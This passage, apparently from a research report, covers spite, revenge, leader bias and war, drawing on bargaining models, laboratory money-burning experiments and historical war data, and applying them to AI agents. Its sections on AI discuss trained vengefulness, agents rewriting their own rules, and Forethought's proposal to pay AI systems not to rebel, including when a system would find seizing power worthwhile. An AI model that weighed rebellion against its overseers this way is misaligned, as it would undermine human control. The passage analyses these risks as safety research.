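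A rule can also limit the punishment. If an agent loses 1 unit by causing 5 units of damage, it loses 0.5 by causing 2.5. An attacker who is certain to suffer 2.5 units of damage will not attack for a gain of 2. If a false alarm leads two agents that both follow the rule to punish each other, each loses 3 units instead of 6. The rule is therefore worth following as long as there are fewer than two false alarms for every three attacks deterred, which is twice as many as the larger punishment allows. By contrast, a vengeful agent that values each unit of damage at 0.5 and loses 0.2 by causing it gains from every further unit, so it will do as much damage as it can.

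A mild punishment deters attackers only if they are fairly sure it will follow. If an attack gains them 2, the damage multiplied by the chance of suffering it has to exceed 2. If they think there is only a 40% chance of retaliation, the damage has to exceed 5, but if they can read the rule in the victim's code, any damage above 2 is enough. Transparency therefore makes it easier to deter attacks without vengefulness, though it also increases the rewards for being vengeful. Developers who want AI systems to deter attacks could give them visible rules for proportionate retaliation before selection makes them vengeful.

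Selection may still produce vengefulness first. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that training might arrive at an intrinsic wish to punish more easily because it might be simpler than working out the best punishment in each case. It also expects agents to protect their preferences from change. A calculating agent that could rewrite itself after an attack would delete its rule to retaliate, because the attack is already over and retaliating would lower its payoff by 1. A vengeful agent would not want to delete its wish to punish. A rule can therefore be as credible as a preference only if the agent cannot change it.

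Selection is also poor at limiting punishments that rarely happen. The center's example is the grim trigger strategy, in which an agent cooperates until the other side defects once and then defects forever. If everyone in a population follows it, nobody ever defects, so the harsh part of the strategy never lowers anyone's score. Suppose one agent would answer an attack by inflicting 50 units of damage and losing 10 itself, and another would inflict 2.5 and lose 0.5. If nobody attacks, the two score the same. If one meeting in a thousand sets off a false alarm, the harsher agent loses only about 0.01 more per meeting, leaving aside any retaliation it provokes. With such a small difference, selection might take a very long time to eliminate the harsher agent. The harshness would matter when two powerful systems had their first serious misunderstanding, and by then there might be no further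 rounds of selection to correct it.

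## Decision makers who do not pay for the wars they start

A leader can start a war without wanting revenge or valuing victory if other people will suffer most of the losses. Fearon's model leaves such leaders out, but the economists Jackson and Morelli modeled them in *Political Bias and War* (2007).

Their model has two countries, each with some wealth. A war destroys a share C of each country's wealth, whoever wins, and the winner also takes a share G of the loser's prewar wealth. In each country one decision maker, such as a monarch or the median voter, chooses between war and peace. The decision maker's political bias, B, is the share of any spoils they would collect divided by the share of the country's wealth they have at risk. A dictator who owns 5% of the country's wealth and would take 15% of the spoils has a bias of 3. A leader with a bias of 1 weighs a war as the country as a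 whole would. Bias can be below 1, for instance if a politician expects to lose office after a defeat.

### When a leader wants war

If a country would win with probability p, its leader wants war when

B × p × G × (the rival's wealth) > (C + (1 − p) × G) × (its own wealth).

The left side is the country's expected spoils multiplied by the leader's bias. The right side is the country's expected losses from destruction and defeat.

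Suppose two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. War would destroy a fraction C = 10% of each country's wealth, and the winner would take a fraction G = 20% of the loser's. On average, each country would gain 10 in spoils and lose 20, half from destruction and half from the risk of defeat. A leader with bias B values the spoils at 10B, and so wants war if 10B is more than 20, which means B is above 2. With equal wealth and even odds, the threshold for B is 1 + 2C/G.

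Being poorer than a rival can have the same effect as bias. If the odds stay even but one country has wealth of 40 and its rival has 100, the poorer country's threshold falls to 0.8. Even an unbiased leader there would then want war, because the country has little to lose and a lot to win.

### When a payment can prevent it

A country that wants peace can offer to pay for it. Suppose country 1's leader has a bias of 1 and country 2's leader has a bias of 3. Leader 2 counts the spoils as 30 and the losses as 20, so war is worth 10 to them. Jackson and Morelli assume that leaders keep the same share of a payment as they do of spoils. Leader 2 therefore values a payment at three times its amount, so a payment of 3.33 makes peace as good as war. Leader 1 expects to lose 10 from war and would pay up to 10 to avoid it, so any payment between 3.33 and 10 keeps the peace.

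If leader 1's bias is 1.9 instead, leader 1 still doesn't want war, but counts the spoils as 19 against losses of 20 and so would give up only 1 to avoid it. Leader 2 still wants 3.33, so the two countries go to war even though both leaders know the odds and the losses and could make a binding deal.

Let p be country 2's chance of winning and let country 2 be the one that wants war. A payment can prevent the war if

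C/G ≥ (1 − p)(B1 B2 − 1) / (1 + B2 × w1/w2),

where w1 and w2 are the two countries' wealth. With biases of 1 and 3, the right side is 0.25, which is below the 0.5 in the example. With biases of 1.9 and 3, it is about 0.59. If both leaders are unbiased, it is zero, so some payment always works. Jackson and Morelli offer this as an explanation of why democracies rarely fight each other, on the assumption that democratic leaders are less biased on average. They did not measure the bias of any actual government, and they point out that two democracies with sufficiently biased leaders could still go to war.

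In this model, bias is more likely to cause war than indifference to destruction, which narrows the bargaining range but seldom closes it. A leader who ignores only the destruction still counts lost territory as a loss. One side's conquest is the other side's loss, so the two leaders cannot both expect to gain from a war. Biased leaders also discount the territory they might lose, so both can expect to gain.

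Liu (2021), in *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining*, uses the milder version, in which bias changes only how much of the war's cost a leader bears. A settlement is still available when both sides know everything, but when they do not, this bias can make war impossible to rule out. Suppose each country's army is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only its own government knows which. A strong army beats a weak one 70% of the time, and equal armies each win half the time, so a strong country expects to win 60% of the time on average. If war costs each country 0.12 of the prize, a strong country expects 0.48 from fighting. Any country could claim to be strong, so a settlement that is certain to prevent war has to give each side at least 0.48. This is possible because the two shares total 0.96 of the prize. If the leaders decide alone and bear only half the costs, a strong country's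 leader expects 0.54. The two shares would then have to total at least 1.08, which is more than the whole prize, so no mediator can guarantee peace.

### Why a country might choose a biased leader

A biased leader can be good for a country's ordinary citizens, because rivals will pay to avoid war with that leader. Suppose each country in the example can choose a leader with a bias of 1 or 3, and the two sides always agree on the smallest payment that prevents war. The table shows a country's average gain or loss.

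| Own leader's bias | Rival leader's bias is 1 | Rival leader's bias is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −3.3 |
| 3 | +3.3 | −10 |

If the rival has an unbiased leader, a country does better with a biased one. If the rival's leader is already biased, the country does better to choose an unbiased leader and pay the rival. One country therefore ends up with a biased leader and the other with an unbiased one, as in the hawk-dove game. Jackson and Morelli prove more generally that when countries can pay each other and keep their promises, there is always a peaceful equilibrium, and in every peaceful equilibrium at least one country chooses a biased leader.

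This stops being safe when countries have to choose leaders before they know what a war would bring. In another of their examples, war destroys 10% of each country's wealth, and the winner takes either 40% or 60% of the loser's. If country 1 chooses a leader with a bias of 2, it will never fight, and will collect a payment of 5 if the spoils turn out to be small or 10 if they turn out to be large. If it chooses a leader with a bias of 3, it will collect 10 if the spoils are small but go to war if they are large. The more biased leader is better for the country's citizens on average if they are more than 80% sure that the spoils will be small, so they would knowingly accept up to a 20% chance of war.

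Jackson and Morelli point out that enforceable treaties could therefore indirectly cause war, since a country gains from a biased leader only if others can buy that leader off. Technology that let AI systems trust each other's promises could have the same effect. A company or government might get better terms from its rivals by showing them that its negotiating system is reckless, just as a visibly vengeful agent might.

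### What human leaders stand to lose

Real leaders may care less about spoils than about what happens to them after they leave office, and the political scientists Goemans and Chiozza have studied how that prospect affects decisions about war. Leaders seem to start wars to keep power only when they are afraid of being overthrown. International conflict affects a leader's chance of an irregular removal, such as a coup, but barely changes the chance of a regular one, such as an election defeat. This difference is one reason the evidence has been mixed for the old suspicion that leaders who are about to lose power start wars to keep it.

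Suppose a ruler has a 60% chance of dying in a coup if the country stays at peace. If the country goes to war, the ruler has a 50% chance of winning, and will be safe after a victory but die after a defeat. The ruler is therefore more likely to survive by going to war (50%) than by staying at peace (40%), even if the war is a disaster for the country.

A personal stake can also make a leader less willing to compromise. *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* (Debs and Goemans, 2010) presents a model in which leaders concede more for peace when the outcome of a dispute has less effect on whether they stay in office, and when losing office has milder consequences. Debs and Goemans report that the model predicts which kinds of non-democratic government get into wars. In Jackson and Morelli's model, leaders become more peaceful as they have more to lose in a war, but a leader who will go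 to prison for giving up a province has a lot to lose from a settlement.

### Weapons that spare the attacker's soldiers

Drones and other remote weapons reduce an attacker's costs of war without changing its goals. In the earlier example, where A has to guess B's cost of war, the risk of war was 25% when war also cost A 0.1. If war costs A nothing, A raises its demand from 0.55 to 0.6 and the risk rises to 50%. The risk would also be 50% if war still cost A 0.1 and A had a spite weight of 1, but here A wishes B no harm.

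Experiments on public opinion mostly suggest that people are more willing to support force when it puts fewer soldiers at risk. In *Prone to Drone*, Shelby found that people saw drones as less risky than ground troops and were more willing to support using force with them. A survey experiment described in The American Prospect found that expected military casualties lowered support for using force, and that replacing soldiers with drones noticeably raised it. Expected civilian casualties lowered support the most, and drones do not remove that risk. The sample was not random, so the results may not represent Americans in general. In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, Walsh and Schulzke conclude from survey experiments that the effects are "important but nuanced". These experiments measure reactions to scenarios, and governments do not always do what the public wants.

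Remote weapons also make threats easier to believe. *Autonomous Weapons And Coercive Threats*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that a much stronger state can show it is serious by using autonomous weapons instead of a costly signal such as a tripwire (a small garrison whose deaths would draw the state into the war). The political scientist Zegart, quoted in Stanford FSI's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*, similarly argues that if only one side has armed drones, it can carry out its threats while losing almost nothing itself and doing great harm to its target. In Fearon's model, that would let the attacker demand much more without a war. Zegart also expects targets to develop countermeasures, so the advantage may not last.

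The same weapons could make crises less likely to grow. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) says scholars increasingly agree that drones lead governments to start more conflicts, but have paid much less attention to what happens afterwards. It argues that losing a drone should provoke less retaliation than losing a crewed aircraft, because the loss is less likely to anger leaders and gives them less reason to weaken the rival's forces. If this is right, remote weapons might cause more small clashes but not more large wars.

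### AI agents with nothing at stake

Lin-Greenberg's argument might extend to AI agents, since destroying a server with a backup elsewhere may provoke even less anger than shooting down a drone. But the agent could also make the decisions, and it might have much less to lose than any human leader.

Losses can deter an AI system from starting a war only if it takes them into account. A system that can restart from stored files need not fear the destruction of the computers it runs on, but it may still care about its factories or its owner's cities. Likewise, a system that owns nothing can be deterred if it cares about what others own.

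Suppose the two countries in the main example, with wealth of 100 each, hand their decisions to AI agents, and country 2's agent cares only about how much land it captures. Because it ignores losses, its bias is in effect infinite, and it wants war whenever it has any chance of winning. It will accept peace only for a payment of at least 10, the amount it expects to capture. An unbiased rival would pay at most 10, its average loss from war. If war destroyed only 5% of each country's wealth instead of 10%, the rival would pay at most 5, and no payment would work. Such an agent is therefore especially dangerous when war destroys little, which might be true of a conflict fought by breaking into computers. If both countries had agents like this, both would want war and neither would pay to avoid it.

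The agent would be much safer if the developer made a small change and scored it on land lost as well as land captured, even if the score still ignored destruction. The agent would then expect to gain 10 and lose 10 from a war, so war would be worth nothing to it and even the smallest concession would persuade it to settle.

An agent that loses nothing in a war can still give full weight to the losses of its principal, whoever it acts for. In Jackson and Morelli's terms, such an agent has a bias of 1 and is as safe as an unbiased leader. The danger is that it might count only part of those losses. If an agent counts all of the country's gains but only a fraction w of its losses, its bias is 1/w, and in the main example it would choose war if w were below one half. This could happen unintentionally, for instance if developers measured captured territory precisely but left out the deaths of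 conscripts because they were harder to score. Simulated wars are one place to look for such omissions.

An agent that faithfully weighs its principal's costs also takes on the principal's bias. If it perfectly served a dictator with a bias of 3, it would have a bias of 3 too, and no fear of its own death to hold it back.

### Giving AI systems something to lose

If an AI agent risks nothing by fighting, one remedy is to give it something to lose. Forethought, a research organization, suggests paying AI systems for their work so that they have a reason not to rebel against people. This could be very expensive, because an AI system that values each extra dollar equally and thinks it has a 50% chance of seizing everything will cooperate only if people offer it more than half of everything.

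Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to value each extra dollar less than the one before. In its main example, a system with $w gets a utility of 1 − e^(−0.01w), so unlimited wealth is worth 1 and a few hundred dollars is worth nearly as much. If the system has an even chance of seizing unlimited wealth, rebelling is worth 0.5 to it. If it also sees a 51% chance that people will pay what they promise, an offer of about $394 is enough to make it cooperate. Spread over time at a discount rate of 10% a year, that is about 10 cents a day.

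Forethought distinguishes a model from its instances, the separate copies of it that run at the same time. If instances care about one another's income as much as their own, paying one satisfies them all. If each cares only about its own income, people have to pay each one separately. Forethought recommends doing this because the sums are so small.

The main objection is that an agent with something to lose may fight to keep it. Fearon's declining states do this, and an AI system might too if it had savings and expected people to confiscate them. Whether a stake makes a system peaceful depends on whether it thinks the stake is safer in peace or in rebellion. In Forethought's example, the system will cooperate only if it thinks people are more likely to pay it than its rebellion is to succeed. An offer of about $110 is enough to win its cooperation if it sees a 75% chance of payment, but no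 offer is enough at 49%. Promises therefore have to be credible, and Forethought suggests building up a long public record of keeping them.

This objection is weaker for a system that already wants resources, because it has a reason to rebel whether or not anyone pays it. It is stronger for a system with no interest in owning anything, because giving that system property and teaching it to value the property could create a motive for war. Goldstein's suggestion that AI systems might have their own territory carries the same risk.

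Having something to lose also makes a decision maker a target. In Jackson and Morelli's model, a country that keeps winning wars eventually stops wanting them, because it has more to lose and its smaller neighbors have little worth taking. But if the country's wealth does little to improve its chance of winning, poor countries have more reason to attack it. AI systems with no property might likewise attack one that has valuable property.

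A payment to avoid war can also shift the balance of power. Jackson and Morelli give an example in which neither country can commit to peace after a payment. Country 2 has a leader with a bias of 4, and country 1 would pay up to 10 out of wealth of 100 to avoid war. A payment of 10 would raise country 2's chance of winning from 50% to 75%, so it would take the money and attack. A payment of 8 would hardly change the odds and would prevent war. Paying an AI system in computer chips could cause the same problem, although the payments Forethought has in mind would probably be too small to matter.

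Forethought accepts that payment would not restrain an AI system that was almost certain its rebellion would succeed. Payment would also fail to restrain a system that was too risk-averse, because such a system would rather steal $10 with near certainty than wait for a larger payment that might not come.

Hostile preferences could also defeat the scheme, because money does not replace revenge or victory. In Forethought's example, the system thinks there is a 51% chance that people will pay, so even an unlimited offer is worth only 0.51 to it, while rebelling is worth 0.5. If revenge made the fighting itself worth more than 0.01 to the system on the same scale, no offer would be enough. If the system thought there was a 90% chance that people would pay, an offer could outweigh a desire for revenge worth up to 0.4.

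## Experiments on spite and revenge in people

Economists and psychologists have measured spite and vengefulness in people for more than two decades, which makes people the natural comparison for AI systems. Language models also learn from text that people wrote, so their training data includes human attitudes to revenge. In most of the experiments, strangers receive small sums of money and can reduce one another's earnings without gaining anything themselves. The amount they will pay to do this suggests how much they value the other person's loss.

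### Paying to destroy other people's money

Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, put 116 people, most of them students, into anonymous groups of four. The players first made a series of bets. Two players in each group, chosen only by the alphabetical order of their surnames, got larger stakes and then a gift, which left them with about £11 on average, compared with about £6 for the others. Everyone could then pay to destroy the other players' money, at 2p to 25p per pound destroyed, depending on the group.

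Of these players, 62.5% destroyed some money, and the average player lost almost half of their earnings. Zizzo and Oswald had expected a price of 25p to deter nearly everyone. It reduced how much people destroyed but not how many of them destroyed something, and players who faced this price spent about 15% of their own earnings on destroying money.

A player who pays 25p to destroy a pound, purely because they value the other's loss, has a spite weight of at least 0.25. Two rivals with that weight would keep 60% of the ordinary bargaining range. For the range to disappear, each would have to be willing to pay a pound to destroy a pound, and Zizzo and Oswald never charged that much. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, a review by Jeon and Mago (2026), reports that destroying costs less than the damage it does in almost all such experiments. The experiments can therefore show that many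 people will pay to do harm when it costs them less than it costs the victim, but they provide little evidence about whether anyone is hostile enough to make peace impossible.

Many of Zizzo and Oswald's players also had motives other than spite. Most destroyed the richest players' money first, and those who had missed out on the gifts destroyed gift money more readily than money won by betting. One player who had received a gift and won the most wrote afterwards that he knew the others would "fry" him, so he destroyed their money first. In *Fear the Evil Eye*, Zizzo removed this reason for striking first by carrying out only one randomly chosen player's decisions, so nobody had to worry about what the others were doing. Almost half the players still destroyed money.

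Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, also tried to remove unfairness as a motive. Forty Dutch students earned money by rating magazine advertisements, and both members of a pair could expect to earn the same amount. After each round, each student could destroy up to 80 cents of their partner's earnings. When the partner could see exactly how much the student had destroyed, students destroyed something in 8.5% of decisions. When the experimenters also destroyed a random amount, so that the partner couldn't tell how much the student had destroyed, the figure rose to 39.4%. Abbink and Sadrieh attributed the destruction to a pleasure in being nasty.

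Destroying another player's money was free in this experiment. In *The Moral Costs of Nastiness*, Abbink and Herrmann (2009) had people play a similar game once and charged them for destroying. Jeon and Mago report that the charge was a fifth of the damage, and that about 26% of players destroyed money when they could hide having done so and 10% when they could not.

### Malice or fear

In most of these games, both players can destroy each other's money, so people who expect their partner to do so may retaliate in advance. Among players who destroyed money in Abbink and Herrmann's game, 56% expected their partner to do the same when the choice was hidden, and 86% did when it was open.

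One way to test whether people attack out of fear is to let only one player do harm. Jeon and Mago describe an experiment by Abbink and de Haan in which pairs of players built up earnings over several rounds. A player could pay to "deactivate" the other, wiping out the other's earnings and any chance of striking back. When only one player had this option, nobody used it, but when both had it, the rate of destruction was 78%. In a simpler version, Simunovic and colleagues found a rate of 4% when one player could attack and about one half when both could. When they added a way to defend against an attack, most of the people who had struck first, who resemble Fearon's gunslingers, chose to defend themselves instead.

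Some people seem to act out of malice even when fear is not a motive. When only one player had the power to destroy, Kessler and colleagues found that 15.5% of those players used it, and Chowdhury and colleagues found that about 11% did.

In *Money burning is driven by reciprocity rather than spite*, Staněk, Krčál and Čellárová (2025) separated the motives more carefully. They gave 300 Czech and Slovak students several chances to destroy 30 crowns (a little over a euro) of a partner's money at no cost to themselves. The students said what they would do if the partner had chosen to destroy their money and if the partner had not. To test for a dislike of inequality alone, the experiment also let them destroy the money of a richer partner who had no decisions to make.

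| Type of student | Share of the 300 |
|---|---|
| Never destroys money | 45.3% |
| Destroys money only if the partner does | 45% |
| Does the same, and also destroys a richer inactive partner's money | 6% |
| Always destroys money | 1.7% |
| Inconsistent | 2% |

Harming a partner cost the students nothing, but only five were spiteful in the sense that they would harm a partner who had done nothing to them. Staněk and colleagues don't regard the large group who answered harm with harm as antisocial, because they left peaceful partners alone. But this group's behavior fits the definition of a punitive preference, because their partner had already decided and the two would not meet again, so retaliating could not protect them.

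By these figures, about 53% of the students would destroy money if they were all sure that their partner would, and only 1.7% if they were all sure that their partner would not. In the ordinary version of the game, where they had to guess, 8.6% did. The same people can therefore be peaceful or destructive depending on what they believe about one another, which suggests that mutual transparency might help prevent destruction. An experiment by Jauernig and Uhl, which Staněk and colleagues cite, also supports this. Players could bind themselves not to destroy anything, and those who did were harmed less often by others than those who did not.

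Staněk and colleagues also failed to replicate the gap between open and hidden destruction that Abbink and Sadrieh had used as evidence of pleasure in harm. Their sample was large enough to have a 93% chance of detecting a gap of the size that Abbink and Herrmann had reported. Sanjaya (2023) disagrees with them in *Antisocial behavior in experiments*, a review of 46 studies, and names pure spite and a wish to reduce inequality as the main motives. Staněk and colleagues have better evidence on motives, because most earlier experiments could not distinguish spite from expected retaliation, but their evidence comes from a single sample of students in one country.

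### Punishing generous players

People also pay to hurt others who have benefited them. In a public goods game, each member of a group decides how much money to put into a common pot, which the experimenter increases and shares equally among all the members. If each token pays 0.4 tokens to each of four players, the group gains 0.6 from every token, but the player who gave it loses 0.6. Players then see what the others gave and can pay to reduce one another's earnings. Punishing people who give little makes sense, because it may persuade them to give more.

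Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran such games with 16 comparable groups of participants around the world. In some places, people punished only those who gave little, while in others they punished the most generous players as much as those who gave little. *Understanding and addressing cultural variation in costly antisocial punishment* lists students in Boston, Melbourne, Chengdu and Zurich among those who quickly learned to cooperate, and students in Muscat, Istanbul, Minsk and Athens among those who often punished people more generous than themselves.

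In some groups, so many people punished generosity that the option to punish no longer increased cooperation. Herrmann and colleagues found that such punishment was more common in countries where the rule of law and norms of civic cooperation were weak. The economist Herbert Gintis linked it to a lack of democracy, but National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* points out that China scores poorly on measures of democracy and still had relatively little such punishment. With only 16 groups, it is hard to choose between these explanations.

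The punishers' motives are also hard to know. Some might resent people who make them look stingy, and Jeon and Mago mention research suggesting that punishing generous players can be a way to gain status. *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) excludes games with a single round of punishment from its statistical review because the motives are so unclear. Someone who punishes an average contributor may be spiteful, or may hope the contributor will give more next time.

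Herrmann and colleagues found that punishment improved cooperation only where people broadly agreed on who deserved it. Whatever the punishers' motives, this matters for proposals to have AI systems deter attacks by punishing attackers.

### Revenge that cannot deter

Experimenters can separate revenge from deterrence by hiding the punishment from its target, since a punishment can't deter someone who never learns of it. Crockett and colleagues did this in 2014. Participants could pay to reduce the earnings of someone who had treated them or another player unfairly, and they often did so even when the target would never find out. Some of this hidden punishment could reflect a dislike of unequal earnings rather than a desire for revenge.

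The psychologists Carlsmith and Darley asked people to set punishments for various offenses. Participants fit the punishment to the past offense more than to the future harm that punishing might prevent. Deterrence, for example, would require a heavier penalty for an offense that usually goes undetected, but participants took little account of how often an offense is detected.

Jackson, Choi and Gelfand concluded in a 2019 review that deterrence may be among the weaker motives for revenge. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites evidence from the review that people don't consciously consider deterrence when deciding how to take revenge, and may take it in ways that make no sense as deterrence. The center suggests that vengefulness either evolved for deterrence and carries over into situations where it is useless, or has some other origin.

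These findings are compatible with Frank's theory of anger, in which vengeful people need not be thinking about deterrence. In the experiments, people still wanted revenge when nobody could see the result. An AI system that became vengeful because vengefulness was useful as a threat might likewise take revenge in secret, even though this would deter nobody.

In experiments, bystanders punish too. Jeon and Mago describe a large study in Japan in which Takahashi and Tanaka let people pay to reduce donations to businesses that had stayed open when the government asked them to close during the COVID-19 pandemic. People were willing to pay, but their willingness depended on what they believed about the offense, and they would not pay once they learned that a business had taken safety precautions or was at risk of bankruptcy.

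Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, gave 491 people in Britain 40p each, which they could spend on reducing the bonuses of strangers who had counted pictures in a grid, some with help from a language model. Although nobody in the study had harmed them, participants destroyed an average of 36% of the bonus when the stranger had relied on the model for every task. They also destroyed more of the bonus when strangers claimed not to have used the model than when records showed that they had not.

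The center notes that researchers dispute whether bystanders often punish wrongdoers outside the laboratory. In an experiment, a bystander receives some money and a safe way to punish a culprit. A real bystander can also gossip, avoid the culprit or walk away, and may face retaliation for getting involved. This doubt matters less for revenge by victims, which occurs in many settings outside the laboratory.

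### How the experiments shape what people do

Karakostas and colleagues combined 95 studies with 24,086 participants in 38 countries. On average, people took about 30% of their opportunities to destroy something, but the rate depended heavily on the game. It was 60% in vendetta games, where two players take turns and can steal from each other at a cost, and 14% in games where people can contribute to a common good and then punish each other. A single figure is therefore a poor measure of human spitefulness.

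Some of the destruction may happen because people can destroy money and have nothing else to do. Jeon and Mago report that Müller and colleagues greatly reduced destruction by adding another activity to the game, and almost eliminated it by describing the money as the group's common property. Abbink and Sadrieh's students had plenty of work to do and still destroyed money, so boredom cannot explain all of the destruction.

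Karakostas and colleagues found that people destroy more when they have to say in advance what they would do in every possible situation. Niszczota and Grützner used this method, as did Staněk and colleagues for the question about retaliation, so both studies may overstate how punitive people are. But Karakostas and colleagues also found more destruction in online and field experiments than in laboratories, and no sign that journals favor studies that find a lot of destruction.

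Experiments with stakes of a few pounds provide little evidence of how people behave when they could lose a city. The games also seldom distinguish spite from a taste for inflicting harm, because players can usually destroy money but not take it. Researchers could distinguish the two by letting players choose between destroying a pound of the other's money and accepting a pound from the other as a gift.

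Anonymous strangers probably bring out less hostility than real enemies would. In a study by Simunovic and colleagues, sorting people into arbitrary groups made no difference to how often they attacked, but real divisions often do make a difference. Jeon and Mago describe a study by Bauer and colleagues in which teenagers in Slovakia were more than twice as likely to copy a peer's destructive choice when the victim belonged to the Roma minority. When their peers were peaceful, the discrimination almost disappeared.

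Governments also make decisions in groups, and groups can be more destructive than individuals. In experiments with more than 10,000 people, another team led by Bauer found that the rate of destruction rose from about 4% to 13% when people decided as part of a group and nobody could tell who was responsible. The rate fell when members had to justify their choices to one another.

Chuah and colleagues ran the experiment most closely related to war, studying Acehnese and Javanese people in Indonesia after the civil conflict of 1976 to 2005. Those who had lived through the conflict were more likely to destroy another player's money, especially if that player belonged to the other ethnic group. If the conflict caused this difference, hostile preferences can be a result of war as well as a cause of it.

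## Honor, status and revenge in the record of human wars

Laboratory experiments can show that people will pay to hurt a stranger, but the participants risk far less than leaders who start wars, so those leaders' decisions are better evidence of how much revenge and honor matter when the stakes are high. But researchers cannot randomly assign motives to governments. They have to infer them from documents, a leader's upbringing or opinion surveys, and each method leaves room for other explanations.

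### How often states fight for standing or revenge

In *The Past and Future of War*, the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow listed 94 wars between states since 1648 that caused at least 1,000 combat deaths and involved at least one leading or rising power. He used historians' accounts, and sometimes original documents, to decide why the states that started each war had done so. Some states had more than one motive, so he recorded 107 motives in all.

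| Motive for starting the war | Wars | Share of the 107 motives | Share of the 94 wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing (a state's rank among others) | 62 | 58% | 66% |
| Security | 19 | 18% | 20% |
| Revenge | 11 | 10% | 12% |
| Material interest | 8 | 7% | 9% |
| Other | 7 | 7% | 7% |

Standing was a leading motive for wars in every century, including 21 of 24 in the nineteenth and 17 of 31 in the twentieth. In a later summary, *Most wars are not fought for reasons of security or material interests* (2013), Lebow describes it as a "primary or secondary" motive in the 62 wars.

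A desire for standing works like victory value if a state can gain standing only by winning a war. Lebow argues that military success was historically the main way to win recognition as a great power. A state could gain a province through negotiation, but not the reputation that came from conquering it. By one of Lebow's counts, rising powers started 16 wars, nine of them against weak or declining states, and dominant powers started 21, including 16 against such states. This fits the earlier calculation in which a love of winning closes the bargaining range once victory becomes likely enough. It would also fit ordinary greed, since weak states are easier to take land and wealth from.

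Lebow argues that declining powers often sought revenge by attacking stronger states that had humiliated them, and almost always lost. Sweden attacked Russia in 1707, for example, and the Ottomans did so in the nineteenth century. But he also reports that wars of revenge were nearly always attempts to recover territory lost in an earlier war, as when Austria fought Prussia in the eighteenth century. Returning the territory might have settled some of these disputes, so the eleven wars of revenge are weak evidence that leaders valued harming their enemies for its own sake.

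Austria-Hungary in 1914 is a better example. According to Lebow, after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, hawks including Conrad von Hötzendorf, the chief of the general staff, wanted war with Serbia whatever the consequences. Conrad then sent most of his forces against Serbia, although the main threat was a Russian invasion from the northeast. A commander who cared only about winning the war would have sent most of them against Russia. In Germany in 1918, Admiral Tirpitz and General Ludendorff similarly argued for a last battle on German soil to save the country's honor, though they did not expect to win it.

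A rival can also exploit an agent's concern for honor, using an insult to provoke it into war at a time the rival chooses. In 1870 Bismarck used a telegram, the Ems Dispatch, to goad France into declaring war. Lebow therefore counts Prussia, rather than France, as the initiator.

Lebow links honor and anger to bad judgment. In his list of nine wars that drew in most of the great powers, nearly every state that started one lost. He thinks good information was often available beforehand, but leaders who were angry or seeking honor dismissed it. If he is right, giving such leaders more information would not have prevented these wars. But his selection of cases probably exaggerates the pattern. A limited war grows to this scale when other powers join against the attacker, so the attackers in such wars would tend to lose even if their original plans had been sensible.

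The main weakness of the data is that Lebow judged the motives himself, and he had already published a theory in which standing was central. He tried to compensate by defining security broadly and by giving it the same weight as standing for 1914, although he thinks standing mattered more. Eric Moody, who reviewed *Why Nations Fight*, the book that presents the data, for Strategic Studies Quarterly, was unconvinced that secondary sources could reveal the motives of leaders who died centuries ago. Lebow also gives the number of initiators as 107 in one place and 120 in another.

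Lebow's list is also limited to wars. States seek standing in disputes they settle peacefully too, so his percentages do not show how much the desire for standing raises the risk of war. To learn that, researchers need to compare leaders who care about honor to different degrees.

### Presidents raised in a culture of honor

*Honor and War* (Dafoe and Caughey, 2016) compares how Southern and other American presidents handled foreign disputes. About a third of presidents grew up in the South, which psychologists have long studied as a culture of honor, where people put great weight on being seen to stand up for themselves. The comparison is possible because a president's birthplace has little to do with the foreign disputes that arise during his term. According to ScienceBlog's *U.S. presidents from the South more likely to use force*, the data covered disputes from 1816 to 2010.

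Disputes under Southern presidents were twice as likely to involve the use of force as those under other presidents, lasted twice as long on average and were three times as likely to end in an American victory. Dafoe and Caughey matched cases that were alike in other respects and used permutation tests, which measure how often a difference this large would appear if presidents were labelled Southern at random. They report that other features of Southern presidencies do not seem to explain the pattern, which they illustrate by comparing Kennedy, from Massachusetts, with Johnson, from Texas.

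A doubling is large by the standards of the bargaining model. In the earlier example where A had to guess B's cost of war, a concern for reputation would double the risk of war only if it cancelled A's whole cost of fighting. The comparison is rough, because a use of force can be much smaller than a war.

The higher rate of victory under Southern presidents suggests that they hated to back down. Leaders with that preference would win more often because some of their opponents would back down first, whereas leaders who merely enjoyed fighting would use force more often and for longer but would have no obvious reason to win more. That fits the theory Dafoe and Caughey set out to test, that Southern presidents care more about a reputation for resolve.

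The small number of presidents is the main reason for caution. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Lyndon B. Johnson and John F. Kennedy*, only 11 Southerners have held the office. Disputes under the same president share his advisers, his party and the state of the world at the time, so two or three unusual presidents could produce much of the difference, even if the data contain many disputes. Matching reduces this problem only for characteristics that researchers can measure.

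### Vengeful publics and the descendants of herders

Voters can also push a leader toward war. In *War and Revenge* (2015), Stein asks why some democracies start more conflicts than others, and argues that public opinion explains the difference better than institutions do. People's beliefs about revenge shape their attitudes to war, and these beliefs vary between countries. A leader whose voters believe in revenge can raise support for a war more easily and is therefore more likely to start one.

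Stein compares democracies with one another, so differences between democracies and dictatorships cannot explain her result. The possibility that danger produces both vengefulness and war is harder to rule out. A country with hostile neighbors may fight often, and its people may come to believe in revenge because they have been attacked. The Indonesian experiment in which survivors of civil conflict destroyed more money shows that this is possible.

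Researchers can partly avoid the problem by looking for a cause of vengefulness that is much older than today's conflicts. In *Herding, Warfare, and a Culture of Honor*, Cao, Enke and colleagues (2022) looked at whether a group's ancestors kept herds. Herds are much easier to steal than fields. Psychologists have suggested that herders living far from any police or court therefore needed a reputation for taking revenge, and taught their children to value it.

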